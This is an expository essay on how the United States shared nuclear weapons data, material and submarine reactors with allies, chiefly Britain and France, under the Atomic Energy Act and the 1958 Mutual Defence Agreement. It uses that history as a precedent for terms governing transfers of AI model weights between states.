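# Restricted technology sharing among allies as a precedent for controlled AI transfers

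## Sharing a technology while keeping control of it

In a controlled transfer, one state gives another a technology, or the use of it, under terms that limit what the recipient may do with it. Since the Second World War, the United States has made several such arrangements for nuclear weapons and submarine reactors, nearly all with allies. It has given Britain weapon data and missiles, advised France indirectly on French weapons, and promised Australia submarines with sealed reactors. Governments and companies now have to decide on what terms, if any, foreign states should get the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. In both the nuclear and AI cases, the question is whether a state can share the use of a powerful technology without losing control of it, and whether it matters if the recipient is an ally.

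An ally is unlikely to use the technology against the provider, but it can lose it to spies, sell it, share it with a third country or, after a change of government, stop being an ally. Much of the text of these agreements therefore deals with onward transfer, in which the recipient passes the technology, or knowledge derived from it, to anyone else. In *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered America's allies only as channels through which know-how might reach Communist countries. The board wanted to keep the most important advances from neutral states and share them only with certain allies. Any ally that let such technology reach a Communist country was to receive no more.

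### What changes hands

How much control a provider keeps after a transfer depends first on what it handed over. Nuclear material is the easiest thing to recover. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium and trace where it is and who owns it, and the recipient can ship it back. The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* required the new Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the nuclear programme, to recall material from any domestic user who broke the rules. Secret data could not be recalled, so Congress set criminal penalties for disclosing it, with death as the maximum.

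A recipient can also return a finished object, such as a missile or a jet engine, but its engineers will have had time to study it. How much they learn is uncertain. The Defense Science Board thought that taking a product apart rarely revealed how to design or manufacture the current version.

Design information is even harder to control. People copy and remember drawings, specifications and test data, so returning the originals changes very little. The board called the release of know-how irreversible and added that it gives the recipient a base for later advances of its own.

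A supplier can recover hardly anything once its expert has given a judgement on the recipient's own work. Suppose an engineer describes a design to a visiting specialist, who replies that the approach is wrong. The engineer can now drop a line of work that might have taken years, even though the specialist handed over no drawings. Commenting on a recipient's designs without supplying one is usually called negative guidance. Afterwards, neither side can easily tell which of the recipient's ideas depend on the comment.

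The board's own evidence fits this ordering fairly well. Its members ranked 17 ways of transferring technology in four industries (airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state electronics) by how effectively each passed on know-how. Technical exchange with ongoing contact ranked near the top, engineering documents lower down, and sales of products without maintenance data near the bottom. But consulting ranked just below documents, so the ranking is not evidence that one expert opinion is worth more than a full set of drawings. According to the board, contact was so effective because it was repeated. The recipient asks a question, applies the answer, finds something new and asks again, often for years. The recipient also needed competent people and an adequate industry of its own. The board admitted that its ranking was arbitrary, and many of its members came from companies that stood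 to gain from its advice to free most product sales from control.

Something that is easy to recover can still be dangerous to share, since a recipient that refuses to return plutonium may already have the scarcest ingredient of a bomb. The kinds of transfer also overlap in practice, because a complicated machine usually comes with instructions and training. The American arms export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), therefore cover technical data and services as well as hardware. The Potomac Institute argued in *The Decline and Fall of the ITAR Empire* that these rules mainly restrict information, because treaties and other rules typically govern the export of the weapons themselves.

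### Physical, supply and legal limits

The terms of a transfer can bind the recipient in three ways. A physical limit is built into the object, like a speed governor that prevents a hire van from exceeding a set speed. A supply limit makes the recipient depend on the supplier for something it needs repeatedly, as when a printer's owner must keep buying the maker's cartridges. A legal limit is a promise that the recipient could still break. For example, a tenant who has agreed not to sublet could do so anyway, at the risk of eviction.

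Physical limits require little trust, but they last only until the recipient finds a way round them. Supply limits take effect slowly, because a recipient with stocks can carry on for a while after deliveries stop. They also create dependence, meaning that the recipient continues to need the provider's parts, fuel, servicing, data or consent. A recipient with enough money and engineers may try to end that dependence. Legal limits are easy to write and can cover anything, including knowledge, but they work only if somebody notices a breach and acts on it.

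The Defense Science Board saw that weakness in computer sales to Communist countries. For large machines, the conditions of sale could require the seller to keep staff on site and submit detailed monthly accounts of how the customer used the machine. The board doubted that such measures would reliably expose military use. The seller was responsible for reporting violations, but it wanted to keep the customer and had no diplomatic protection in the customer's country. No safeguard could stop the installation from producing trained programmers who might later work on something else. The board advised the government not to use promises about end use at all for design and manufacturing know-how.

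Once a provider has shared know-how, it can mainly control only what it shares next. The board proposed using this kind of supply limit to penalize careless allies, by giving them no further know-how. Such a penalty works only while the recipient still has something to learn from the provider.

### Model weights

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, the developer repeatedly runs examples through the model and adjusts the weights until its outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help, and can usually change its behaviour by training it further. A developer can also keep the weights on its own machines and let customers send requests over a network, so that they can use the model without holding a copy. Weights fit awkwardly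 among the kinds of transfer described above because the recipient uses them like a finished object but can copy them as easily as a document, so returning one copy doesn't show whether the recipient has kept others.

The nuclear cases are useful because governments wrote down the terms and operated under them for decades, so what a recipient promised can be compared with what happened. They also cover a wide range of transfers, from sealed equipment to spoken advice. The comparison with AI has weaknesses, however. A bomb requires scarce material that inspectors can weigh, while anyone with storage can copy a model file. The American government owned its nuclear material and weapons from the start, whereas private companies own most of the leading AI models. A model can fall behind its successors within months, so a leak has less lasting effects than the loss of a weapon design. Recipients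 also want AI for offices and hospitals as well as for their armed forces. Nuclear history is therefore a better guide to how different kinds of terms work in practice than to how dangerous a particular AI transfer would be.

### From the Quebec Agreement to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Britain and the United States both worked on an atomic bomb early in the Second World War, and at first they shared their results. According to Wikipedia's article *Quebec Agreement*, President Franklin Roosevelt agreed in December 1942 to limit the flow of information to what Britain could use during the war, even if this slowed the American project. Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, protested, and the U.S. State Department's *List of papers* for the 1943 Washington conference includes his message of 27 February asking for cooperation to resume.

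Roosevelt and Churchill settled the dispute on 19 August 1943 with the *Quebec Agreement*. They promised never to use the atomic bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties without each other's consent. These promises bound both sides equally, but Churchill also gave up any post-war industrial or commercial advantage beyond what Roosevelt considered fair.

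The two leaders also agreed to share information to different degrees. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work, and its members and their immediate advisers would exchange everything. Scientists would exchange information freely with counterparts in the same part of the field. The two sides would share information about the design, construction and operation of large plants only by special arrangement, with the committee's approval. Britain would most need this information about plants if it wanted to produce bomb material by itself after the war.

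Britain's dealings with France tested the clause on third parties. Britain had made a deal with the physicist Hans von Halban to share nuclear information with France after the war in exchange for the use of French patents. According to *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958* (Holmes, 2016), the Americans objected that this broke the Quebec terms, and Britain revoked the deal. The legal limit worked in this case, presumably because the Americans found out and Britain still wanted their cooperation.

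In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration, for military and commercial purposes, should continue after the defeat of Japan. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, later summarised the quarrel over wording that followed. In November 1945 President Harry Truman signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation". Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, believed that Britain was entitled to help with its new plutonium programme because it had given up its wartime projects at home. Truman answered that the phrase covered only basic scientific information and that nobody had told him otherwise. American officials also hesitated to help build plutonium reactors in a country so exposed to attack, and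 they feared that a new agreement, once public, would upset negotiations at the United Nations on international control of atomic energy.

Congress then settled the matter with the 1946 McMahon Act, named after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The law barred the Atomic Energy Commission from supplying fissionable material to any foreign government. It also prohibited exchanges of information with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. The law created the category of Restricted Data, which covered secret information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material for power. An international agreement could override the law only if it was made later and approved by the Senate or Congress, and the Quebec Agreement met neither condition.

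Most senators did not know about the Quebec Agreement. Wikipedia's article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* quotes McMahon as telling Churchill in 1952: "If we had seen this Agreement, there would have been no McMahon Act." A courteous remark six years after the vote is weak evidence of what the Senate would have done. The secrecy still hurt Britain, which had a promise from a president but no claim on the legislature that could undo it.

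Britain had some leverage because it had uranium ore. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new supplies equally. By Arneson's account, British stocks grew far beyond current needs while the American programme ran short. In January 1948 the two governments replaced the Quebec Agreement with a looser working arrangement, and Britain lost its say over American use of the bomb. The United States got most of the available ore from then on. The two countries agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed, but Britain had wanted more. Britain also continued to develop its own bomb. Holmes argues that the McMahon Act both crippled and encouraged the British effort to build an independent deterrent.

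The U.S. Congress relaxed the rules in stages. *Public Law 235* (1951) allowed the Commission to share data on reactors and on the production of fissionable material, but not on weapon design. The recipient's security standards had to be adequate, and no nation that threatened American security could qualify. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed broader sharing. Each recipient had to guarantee that it would keep to agreed security standards, would not put transferred material to military use and, except as the agreement specified, would not pass material or Restricted Data to unauthorised persons or beyond its jurisdiction.

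Allies that made "substantial and material contributions" to mutual defence could now also receive some military data for planning and training. They could learn a weapon's size, weight, shape, yield and effects, and how to deliver it, but nothing that would reveal important information about the design of its nuclear components. An ally could therefore plan for the weapon's use without knowing enough to build one. In 1958 Congress opened design data to nations that had already made substantial progress on weapons of their own. That condition is still in the U.S. Code, under the title *The Public Health and Welfare*. Britain signed a treaty with the United States in 1958 to use this change.

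The United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, added limits under international law. It distinguishes the states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) from all others. Article I prohibits these five states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient. It also prohibits them from helping any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire such weapons, but this second ban does not cover help to another nuclear-weapon state. The United States can therefore share weapon design data with Britain without breaching Article I, but it cannot give Britain a complete warhead.

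How the article applies to non-nuclear allies is still disputed. The United States keeps nuclear bombs in several European countries whose aircraft might deliver them in a war. The Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot* (2026) calls the legality of this practice an intractable problem.

The non-nuclear states promise not to receive, make or seek help in making nuclear weapons. They keep a right to peaceful nuclear technology and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which tracks nuclear material through their peaceful facilities. Any party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and it keeps whatever its engineers learned while it was a member.

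## The substantial progress condition in the 1958 Atomic Energy Act amendments

When Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act on 2 July 1958, the Non-Proliferation Treaty was still ten years away and no similar treaty stopped the United States from helping a friendly country build a bomb, so the limits had to come from American law. Most of them are in two sections of the Act, now part of Title 42 of the U.S. Code. Section 91c covers physical things such as weapon parts, reactors and nuclear material, which the president may allow another nation to buy, lease or borrow. Section 144 covers Restricted Data. Both sections bind the provider, limiting what American officials may hand over, and to whom, before any recipient has promised anything.

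### What each kind of help requires

Section 144 sorts information mainly by what the recipient will use it for. Under section 144a, the government may share secret data on civilian reactors, health and safety, and the production of nuclear material, but nothing on how to design or make weapons. Section 144b allows the Defense Department to share what an ally, or an alliance such as NATO, needs to make defence plans, train its forces, judge what an enemy's weapons could do, or develop aircraft or missiles that can carry nuclear weapons. Section 144c covers data on military reactors and data that would help another nation improve its own nuclear weapons.

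Congress also loosened the 1954 rule on planning data. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, it deleted the ban on revealing the design of nuclear components and expressly allowed design information. Even a country with no weapons programme could now learn some design details, because an ally that builds an aircraft to carry a bomb has to know something about the bomb. Sections 144b and 144c therefore differ mainly in the purpose of the data. An ally without its own bomb can learn what it needs to plan for and carry American weapons, but it cannot get data for building its own.

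Section 91c makes similar distinctions among physical items, separating the non-nuclear parts of a weapon from other non-nuclear parts of the weapon system, such as equipment for carrying or releasing a bomb.

| Kind of help | Section | Substantial progress needed? | Further limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence planning data | 144b | No | Only what the recipient needs for the four purposes |
| Weapon design data | 144c(1) | Yes | Must be necessary to improve the recipient's weapons capability |
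| Material for weapons | 91c(4) | Yes | Must be necessary to improve the recipient's weapons capability |
| Non-nuclear parts of weapons | 91c(1) | Yes | For training and readiness |
| Other non-nuclear parts of weapon systems | 91c(1) | No | For training and readiness; must not add significantly to the recipient's weapons capability |
| Military reactors and data about them | 91c(2), 144c(2) | No | None |
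| Material for military reactors | 91c(3) | No | For reactor use only |

The mutual defence condition, which the 1954 Act had already attached to planning data, applies to every row. It requires the recipient to be contributing substantially to a common defence with the United States under an international arrangement. The president must also find that the transfer will promote the common defence and security without unreasonable risk to it.

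The amendments allow design data and weapon material to go to a qualified nation only if they are necessary to improve its weapons, while other allies may receive equipment for carrying a bomb only if it does not significantly improve their ability to make one. Congress evidently wanted American help to substantially benefit an ally that already had the bomb, while contributing as little as possible to the weapons work of an ally that did not.

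The sections also use different verbs, with 144b allowing the United States to "communicate" planning data and 144c allowing it to "exchange" weapon data. A nation with its own programme has results to offer in return, so the substantial progress condition also makes the United States more likely to learn something from the arrangement.

The two governments also need a formal agreement, and Congress kept the power to stop one. Ramey's *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* describes the procedure Congress added in 1958, under which military agreements had to wait sixty days and the two houses could veto them by a joint vote. Ramey regretted that secrecy rules had sometimes prevented a full discussion of policy. During the 1958 debate, members of the House of Representatives asked how they would learn of problems with a proposed agreement. Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic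 Energy, the senators and representatives who oversaw the nuclear programme, promised to report them. Most of Congress therefore had to rely on a few colleagues who had seen the secret details.

### How much progress was enough

The two sections do not define substantial progress. A subcommittee of the Joint Committee held hearings on the bill from 29 January to 28 May 1958, under the title *Amending Atomic energy act of 1954* (1958). The U.S. Congress's *Hearings on Amendment to Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (1958) includes President Dwight Eisenhower's State of the Union address of 9 January, which dealt with the need for cooperation among allies. The first witness was Hyman Rickover, the admiral in charge of the navy's reactors. The committee then drafted its own bill and recommended it to both houses without changes.

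Officials looked to the committee's report for the meaning of "substantial progress." By the usual account, the committee expected a nation to have gone well beyond theoretical knowledge or a limited number of tests, and to have its own weapons laboratories, factories and test site.

The State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* records that in 1960 a French official named Couture asked John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, how France's first two tests affected its eligibility under the substantial progress condition. Couture also asked whether the United States might help France organise underground tests. McCone replied that the answers depended largely on federal law, and that the Joint Committee's report explained how to interpret it.

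Couture also asked whether the Americans would like to send a mission to France to learn more about French progress. As his question suggests, applying the condition requires someone to judge how far a secret weapons programme has come, so an applicant may need to reveal a good deal about its work before it knows whether it will get anything in return. An ally might accept this, but it would be a lot to ask of a country that distrusted the United States.

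### Why Britain qualified and France did not

Britain met the condition easily. It had tested its first atomic bomb in 1952 and begun testing hydrogen bombs in 1957. It produced its own plutonium, had its own weapons laboratory, and used test sites in Australia and the Pacific. It was also a founding member of NATO. Although Congress had written the condition in general terms, Britain was the only American ally that had tested a nuclear weapon. The United States and Britain signed their agreement on 3 July 1958, the day after the amendments became law.

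France did not test a nuclear weapon until 13 February 1960, so before then it failed the condition on any reasonable reading. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, describes Eisenhower as willing to share weapons technology with France. He understood that the French wanted the bomb to rely less on American protection. The Act prevented him from sharing it, and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was uneasy about helping the French.

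France's position after its first tests was less clear. It had laboratories and a test site in the Sahara, but had set off only a couple of explosions. It also had no gaseous diffusion plant, a large and expensive factory for enriching uranium. A committee that wanted more than a limited number of tests could reasonably conclude that France did not yet qualify. The White House avoided saying publicly whether it did. In February 1960 it said it had no amendment to the Act before Congress or in preparation. Eisenhower's staff also drafted a reply for him in case a reporter asked whether France now qualified as Britain did. In the draft, he declined to go into detail.

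The administration offered France a more limited agreement. On 8 April 1960, the Atomic Energy Commission authorised negotiations under sections 91c and 144b, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks. The agreement would provide data and equipment for French NATO forces in France and Germany to train with nuclear weapons, but would not help France design its own.

This kind of agreement fitted NATO's existing system for sharing nuclear weapons. In March 1960 the *Briefing Paper for President's Press Conference* explained that allied forces in Europe already had nuclear-capable aircraft and missiles, while the warheads stayed in a NATO stockpile until war broke out. France refused to accept American nuclear weapons on its territory unless it had primary control over them. Christian Herter, who had succeeded Dulles as Secretary of State in 1959, nevertheless thought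 that the French might want the capability that German forces already had through the stockpile (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Herter to President Eisenhower*). He hoped to conclude the agreement by the end of 1960.

President John F. Kennedy did not send the agreement with France to Congress until September 1961, after France had carried out four nuclear tests. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy compared it to earlier agreements with West Germany, the Netherlands, Turkey, Greece and Italy. None of those countries had tested a bomb, so France's tests had gained it nothing extra under this agreement.

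Meanwhile, Eisenhower had reconsidered the rule itself. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on nuclear sharing describes a study by the State and Defense Departments and the Atomic Energy Commission in the summer of 1960. The National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and defence policy, then discussed the subject several times between 25 August and the end of December. Eisenhower wanted a policy in place before he left office in January, and France was the most urgent case. The Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Nuclear Sharing'* (1960) records three senior officials discussing, on 24 August, a French offer to cooperate fully in NATO in return for American Polaris missiles, which submarines could launch.

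The proposals to loosen the Act met opposition within the government and failed. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code list no changes to section 144 between 1958 and 1994, or to section 91 between 1958 and 1989. Some of the opposition had little to do with how advanced the French programme was. According to the Wilson Center, senior officials feared that a French nuclear force could start an arms race in Western Europe or trigger a nuclear war. They also worried about how West Germany would respond.

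Those worries outlasted Eisenhower's presidency. Some Pentagon officials under Kennedy wanted to help France, but Dean Rusk, the new secretary of state, resisted. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's White House made the refusal formal policy. France's claim to have made substantial progress was much stronger by then, but the Act allows a president to authorise help without entitling any country to it, even one that meets every condition. The law had been an obstacle for Eisenhower, who wanted to share, but under Johnson the policy alone would have kept France out. President Richard Nixon secretly reversed that policy after 1969.

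### Whether the rule rewards building a bomb

The usual argument for the condition is that helping a state that already has nuclear weapons creates no new nuclear power. Britain would have had the bomb even without American data. With it, Britain could avoid repeating work the Americans had already done, and both countries would be better armed against a shared enemy. Giving the same data to West Germany could have created another nuclear state.

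This argument covers only the direct effect on the recipient. Help might also give the recipient a larger or more accurate arsenal, or lead its neighbours to want weapons of their own. American officials worried that helping France would have this second effect on Germany. The argument is therefore strongest when the recipient's neighbours already accept its weapons and do not expect the same help.

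A more awkward objection is that the rule rewards allies for building a bomb, which is the choice the United States least wants them to make. An ally without a weapons programme can never receive American design data, but one that builds laboratories and factories and carries out enough tests may become eligible.

The size of that benefit depends on how much progress the rule requires. If one test were enough, a country could build a crude device and then ask the Americans for a better design. Under a stricter standard, the country would pay most of the development cost itself and need less help by the time it qualified. That weakens the incentive to start a weapons program, but it also gives a country that already has one a reason to continue. When Couture asked how two tests had affected France's eligibility, an obvious next question was how many more France would need.

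There is little sign that the prospect of American help led either Britain or France to start building nuclear weapons. Britain had launched its programme in the 1940s, and France made its main decisions in the mid-1950s, before the condition existed. France also wanted independence from the United States, so it is unlikely to have built a bomb in the hope of receiving American designs. France's 1961 agreement with the United States would have given other allies little reason to copy it, since West Germany had got similar terms without testing a weapon. But these are only two countries, and both had other strong reasons to want the bomb, so they are weak evidence of how the condition would have affected an undecided ally.

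The alternatives to the condition also had problems. Without it, a president could have given bomb designs to any ally that contributed enough to the common defence. The McMahon Act had imposed a nearly complete ban, but Britain built a bomb anyway. The United States could also have offered allies something in return for restraint. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from May 1960, McCone reported that French officials were increasingly aware of how much time and money an enrichment plant would take, and he suggested a deal that would keep France from building one. He had already raised the idea with Francis Perrin, a senior French atomic official, who refused to consider it.

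The objection had real force against the rule as Congress wrote it in 1958, but it has much less now because the Non-Proliferation Treaty removed most of the reward for new nuclear states. The Act sets no deadline for making substantial progress, but the treaty bars the United States from helping any country that had not tested a nuclear device before 1967 to make weapons. That still rules out India, which tested a device in 1974 and now has an arsenal. Of the five nuclear states the treaty recognises, only Britain and France are American allies.

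### The Soviet Union and the mutual defence condition

The substantial progress condition would make little sense by itself, because the Soviet Union would have met even its strictest version. By 1958 the Soviets had been testing atomic bombs for nine years, had also tested hydrogen bombs, and had their own laboratories, factories and test sites. American help would not have created a new nuclear power. That help might also have met section 144c's requirement that it be necessary to improve the recipient's weapons, since the Soviets might have needed it to improve some of theirs.

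Sharing nuclear weapons technology with the Soviet Union would have strengthened the country that the United States most feared. The mutual defence condition ruled this out because the Soviet Union was not contributing to a common defence with the United States, and the required finding about risk would normally have ruled it out too. West Germany, by contrast, was an ally without a weapons programme.

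The mutual defence condition rules out some transfers that the finding about risk could allow, such as help to a rival that might benefit both sides. Suppose a president in 1958 had wanted to give the Soviets secret weapon data that would make an accidental nuclear explosion less likely. He might have concluded in good faith that the transfer would make Americans safer, but section 144c would still have prohibited it because he could not waive the mutual defence condition. Congress made a narrow exception in 1994, when it added section 144d for purposes such as accounting for nuclear material and verifying treaties.

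The mutual defence condition must also continue to be met, because the Act allows the United States to cooperate only "while" the other nation is contributing to the common defence. If an ally changes sides, further deliveries and exchanges must stop, but the ally keeps what it has already learned. An ally that only loosens its ties is a harder case, as when France left NATO's military structure in 1966 but remained a member of the alliance. Neither section specifies how large a contribution must be to count as substantial, so the president has considerable discretion.

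### Why military reactors are different

An ally can receive a submarine reactor without having made any progress on nuclear weapons. Neither section gives a reason, but the rest of the rules suggest one. Congress used the substantial progress condition to avoid helping new countries build bombs, and the plans for a submarine reactor do not explain how to build one. If the condition covered reactors, the United States could share them only with allies that had nuclear weapons. An ally that wanted nuclear-powered submarines would then have a reason to build a bomb first, which is the problem raised in the reward objection.

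The fuel is a weakness in this reasoning. American naval reactors run on highly enriched uranium, which a country could also use in a weapon. Section 91c distinguishes by intended use, requiring an ally to have made progress on weapons before it receives uranium for a bomb, but not before it receives the same uranium for a reactor. An ally that received fuel for a submarine could break its promise and try to divert it to a weapon. A sealed reactor would make that much harder, but section 91c does not require one. The section also allows the government to authorise a private company to supply the reactor, on the terms of the agreement between the two countries. Any physical protection for the fuel therefore depends on what the two governments negotiate.

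## The 1958 US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. A rocket that could reach orbit might soon carry a warhead to the United States, and Eisenhower became more willing to pool research with allies. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to him within days to propose closer cooperation. They met in Washington from 23 to 25 October, and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act.

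Macmillan needed Britain to look like a competent partner. On 10 October a fire had broken out at Windscale, in north-west England, in a reactor that made plutonium for British bombs. He kept the full report on the accident secret, and historians generally think he did so partly to avoid alarming Congress.

Britain's progress towards a hydrogen bomb was also less certain than the public believed. The first tests, over the Pacific in May and June 1957, produced much smaller explosions than the designers wanted. The first clear success came on 8 November, two weeks after the Washington meeting, and a larger one followed in April 1958. Eisenhower had made his promise before Britain proved it could build such a weapon. The tests probably had more influence on how much the Americans would share once the law allowed it than on the promise itself.

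The agreement took effect on 4 August 1958, a month after the signing. It absorbed a narrower 1955 agreement on information for defence planning.

### What moved in the first years

British and American weapon scientists met in Washington in late August 1958 and in New Mexico in mid-September. At first they described their weapons only in outline. Once the Americans found that the British had worked out for themselves how to build a hydrogen bomb, both sides discussed designs in much more detail. Britain's own work had met the legal requirement for sharing, and it also showed the American scientists that they had fewer secrets to protect and might learn something from the British.

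Britain soon dropped its own hydrogen bomb designs in favour of an American one, the Mark 28. The Americans had already tested theirs, but Britain could not have tested new designs because a pause in nuclear testing began in late 1958. Engineers at Aldermaston, Britain's weapons laboratory, adapted the American design to British materials and safety standards. Britain built the warheads itself, and they entered service in the early 1960s. Using the American design saved years of work.

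Article III of the 1958 text, printed in the UK Government's *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958), let an American company sell Britain one complete submarine nuclear propulsion plant and supply replacement fuel for ten years. The company could also share the secret information needed to design, manufacture and operate the plant. Westinghouse sold the plant to Rolls-Royce, and it went into HMS *Dreadnought*, Britain's first nuclear-powered submarine, launched in 1960. Rolls-Royce built the reactor for the next submarine, HMS *Valiant*, itself. The terms pushed Britain towards making its own reactors, whereas Australia is to receive sealed ones.

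The only nuclear material the original agreement covered was submarine fuel. In May 1959 the two governments added Article III bis (UK Government, *Amendment to the Agreement*, 1959), which allowed the United States to supply non-nuclear parts of weapons, and nuclear material for British weapons and military reactors. It also allowed Britain to send material and equipment to the United States.

Britain mainly had plutonium to offer. It sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes between 1960 and 1979, according to the UK Government's *Plutonium and Aldermaston*. In exchange, it received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Plutonium Acquisitions* gives the same quantities but dates the exchange from 1959 to 1980.

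These figures are incomplete. The American total leaves out small amounts of foreign plutonium that remain secret. The British account also lists 0.47 tonnes of plutonium from the United States and the same amount going back, without details of either. Some of these transfers may have been loans, since a British minister told Parliament in 1995 that some plutonium had gone to the United States on loan (Hansard (1995), the parliamentary record).

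Britain sent most of the bartered plutonium, 4.1 tonnes, to the United States between 1964 and 1969, and some of it came from civil power stations. The United States, in this case the recipient, promised in 1964 not to use plutonium from British civil reactors in weapons, although the agreement would have allowed it to. The promise did not cover plutonium from Britain's military reactors, and the United States used some of that in its weapons.

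Britain still gains more from the agreement than the United States does. Joe Pitt-Rashid, a Ministry of Defence official, conceded this to the House of Lords International Agreements Committee in October 2024, as recorded in its *Amendments to the UK-US mutual defence agreement* (2024). He said the agreement had saved Britain a lot of money, but could not say how much. He thought the Americans mainly benefited from having a separate group of scientists look afresh at their problems. Such benefits are hard to measure, and Pitt-Rashid was defending the agreement, so his admission about the balance is more informative than his praise of the British contribution.

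### What each side may do with what it gets

For years the public could not easily find out the agreement's current terms. In 2004 the British government declined to give campaign groups an official version of the amended text. *US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (Butler, 2004) reported the refusal and included a version pieced together from American sources. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes* now has the full text with changes up to July 2024, so readers can compare it, article by article, with the original.

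The agreement's ban on transferring atomic weapons between the two countries has not changed since 1958. However, its definition of a weapon excludes any separable means of carrying it, so the ban does not cover missiles. Other articles allow the United States to supply weapon designs, nuclear material and non-nuclear parts. The Nuclear Information Service, a British research group, counted 955 such parts sent to Britain between 2020 and 2023, according to Salisbury CND's *Briefing on US-UK Mutual Defence Agreement* (2024).

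Because the United States may not give Britain a finished warhead, Britain must make the nuclear components and assemble the weapon itself. It therefore has to keep its own laboratories, factories and trained staff, which makes it less dependent than a country that bought finished warheads. It would still lose a great deal if American parts and data stopped coming.

The limit on use is much vaguer. In 1958 each side promised to use what it received only for making or carrying out defence plans that served their "mutual interests", apart from any agreed civil uses. A 2014 amendment, published by the UK Government, added that defence plans include working out what potential enemies can do. Neither version defines a mutual interest or specifies who decides what counts as one. Since 2024 the two governments have had to settle disagreements through talks, without a court or arbitrator. If Britain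 used American data for a purpose that the United States disliked, the main American remedy would be to send less in future.

Neither country may protect the other's secrets less strictly than it did when the agreement began. The country that provides an item can also decide which categories of people may see it and how widely the recipient may circulate it. The 1958 rules on information covered only classified information, but later amendments extended protection to sensitive unclassified material, including export-controlled technical data.

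### Consent for onward transfer

Under the 1958 wording of Article VII, Britain could pass American secrets to a third country only if the United States had authorised it or had told Britain that it had already given that country the same information. The same rule applied to British secrets in American hands.

The 1959 amendment made it harder for the United States to consent to Britain passing American information to other countries. The United States must now confirm that it has met every requirement of American law for making the transfer directly, and then authorise Britain to make it. If Britain had wanted to give American weapon designs to West Germany in 1960, for example, the United States could not have agreed, because the Atomic Energy Act barred it from giving West Germany those designs itself. The substantial progress condition therefore applied to American data even after it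 had reached Britain, which prevented a president from using Britain to bypass Congress.

The provider's control can extend to facts about a transfer as well as the technology. According to Hansard (1996), the American government asked Britain for permission to publish the total amount of British plutonium it had received, and Britain agreed. This was a minor matter between friendly governments, so it is weak evidence of how the rule would work in a serious dispute, but it shows that the United States also asked for consent when it was the recipient.

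### Mixed material and derived inventions

Rules about origin are hard to apply to nuclear material, because once a British plant melts American and British uranium together, nobody can tell which atoms came from where. The 1959 amendment solved this by letting Britain use part of the mixture for another purpose, or pass it to another country, as long as it keeps an amount of its own equal to what the United States supplied.

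The plutonium exchange shows how much governments must rely on this kind of accounting. Britain reprocessed fuel from civil and military reactors at the same plant. According to *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, the UK Government had no records showing where the atoms from civil fuel ended up. Officials could only check that each customer's account balanced. When the United States promised not to put civil plutonium into weapons, it was in effect promising to keep an equal quantity out of them. That is enough if the aim is to limit how much plutonium goes into weapons, because batches of the same quality are interchangeable.

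This solution does not work for knowledge, because a country cannot hold back an equal amount of an idea. Article IX of the agreement therefore has a different rule for inventions. If a British engineer uses American secrets to invent something, and the British government owns the invention, Britain must give the United States the rights to it in America. The United States also gets a free licence to use the invention elsewhere for government purposes and mutual defence. Britain keeps the rights at home and gets a free licence for its own government's use in America. For inventions mainly useful in producing nuclear material or atomic energy, the free licences generally cover all purposes, including commercial ones. The same rules apply to American inventions that use British secrets.

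These terms stop a recipient from using a patent to charge the provider for an improvement on the provider's own work. They also limit where either side can apply for patents on secret inventions, since a patent application reveals how something works. The article had covered inventions based on classified information or on the equipment and material supplied. The 2024 amendment extended it to inventions that draw on anything shared under the agreement. The amendment also requires both governments to review any publication derived from shared information.

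The article on onward transfer has no such wording. It covers information the other side "made available" and does not mention knowledge the recipient worked out using that information. If British scientists used American data to improve a British design, lawyers could argue over whether the improvement belongs to Britain alone. The two governments may have settled this in separate, unpublished arrangements.

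### What the 2024 amendment made permanent

Unlike most of the agreement, the permission to transfer material and weapon parts had an end date, which the two governments had to keep extending, most recently to 31 December 2024. The UK Government's *Amendment to the Agreement* (2024), signed on 25 July, removed the end date. The changes came into force on 14 November 2024, according to the library record of the *Agreement between the United States of America and the United Kingdom*.

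| Part of the agreement | Terms in 1958–59 | Terms since November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information (Article II) | Either side could end it on one year's notice, at the end of 1969 or at five-year intervals after that | Either side can end it at any time on one year's notice |
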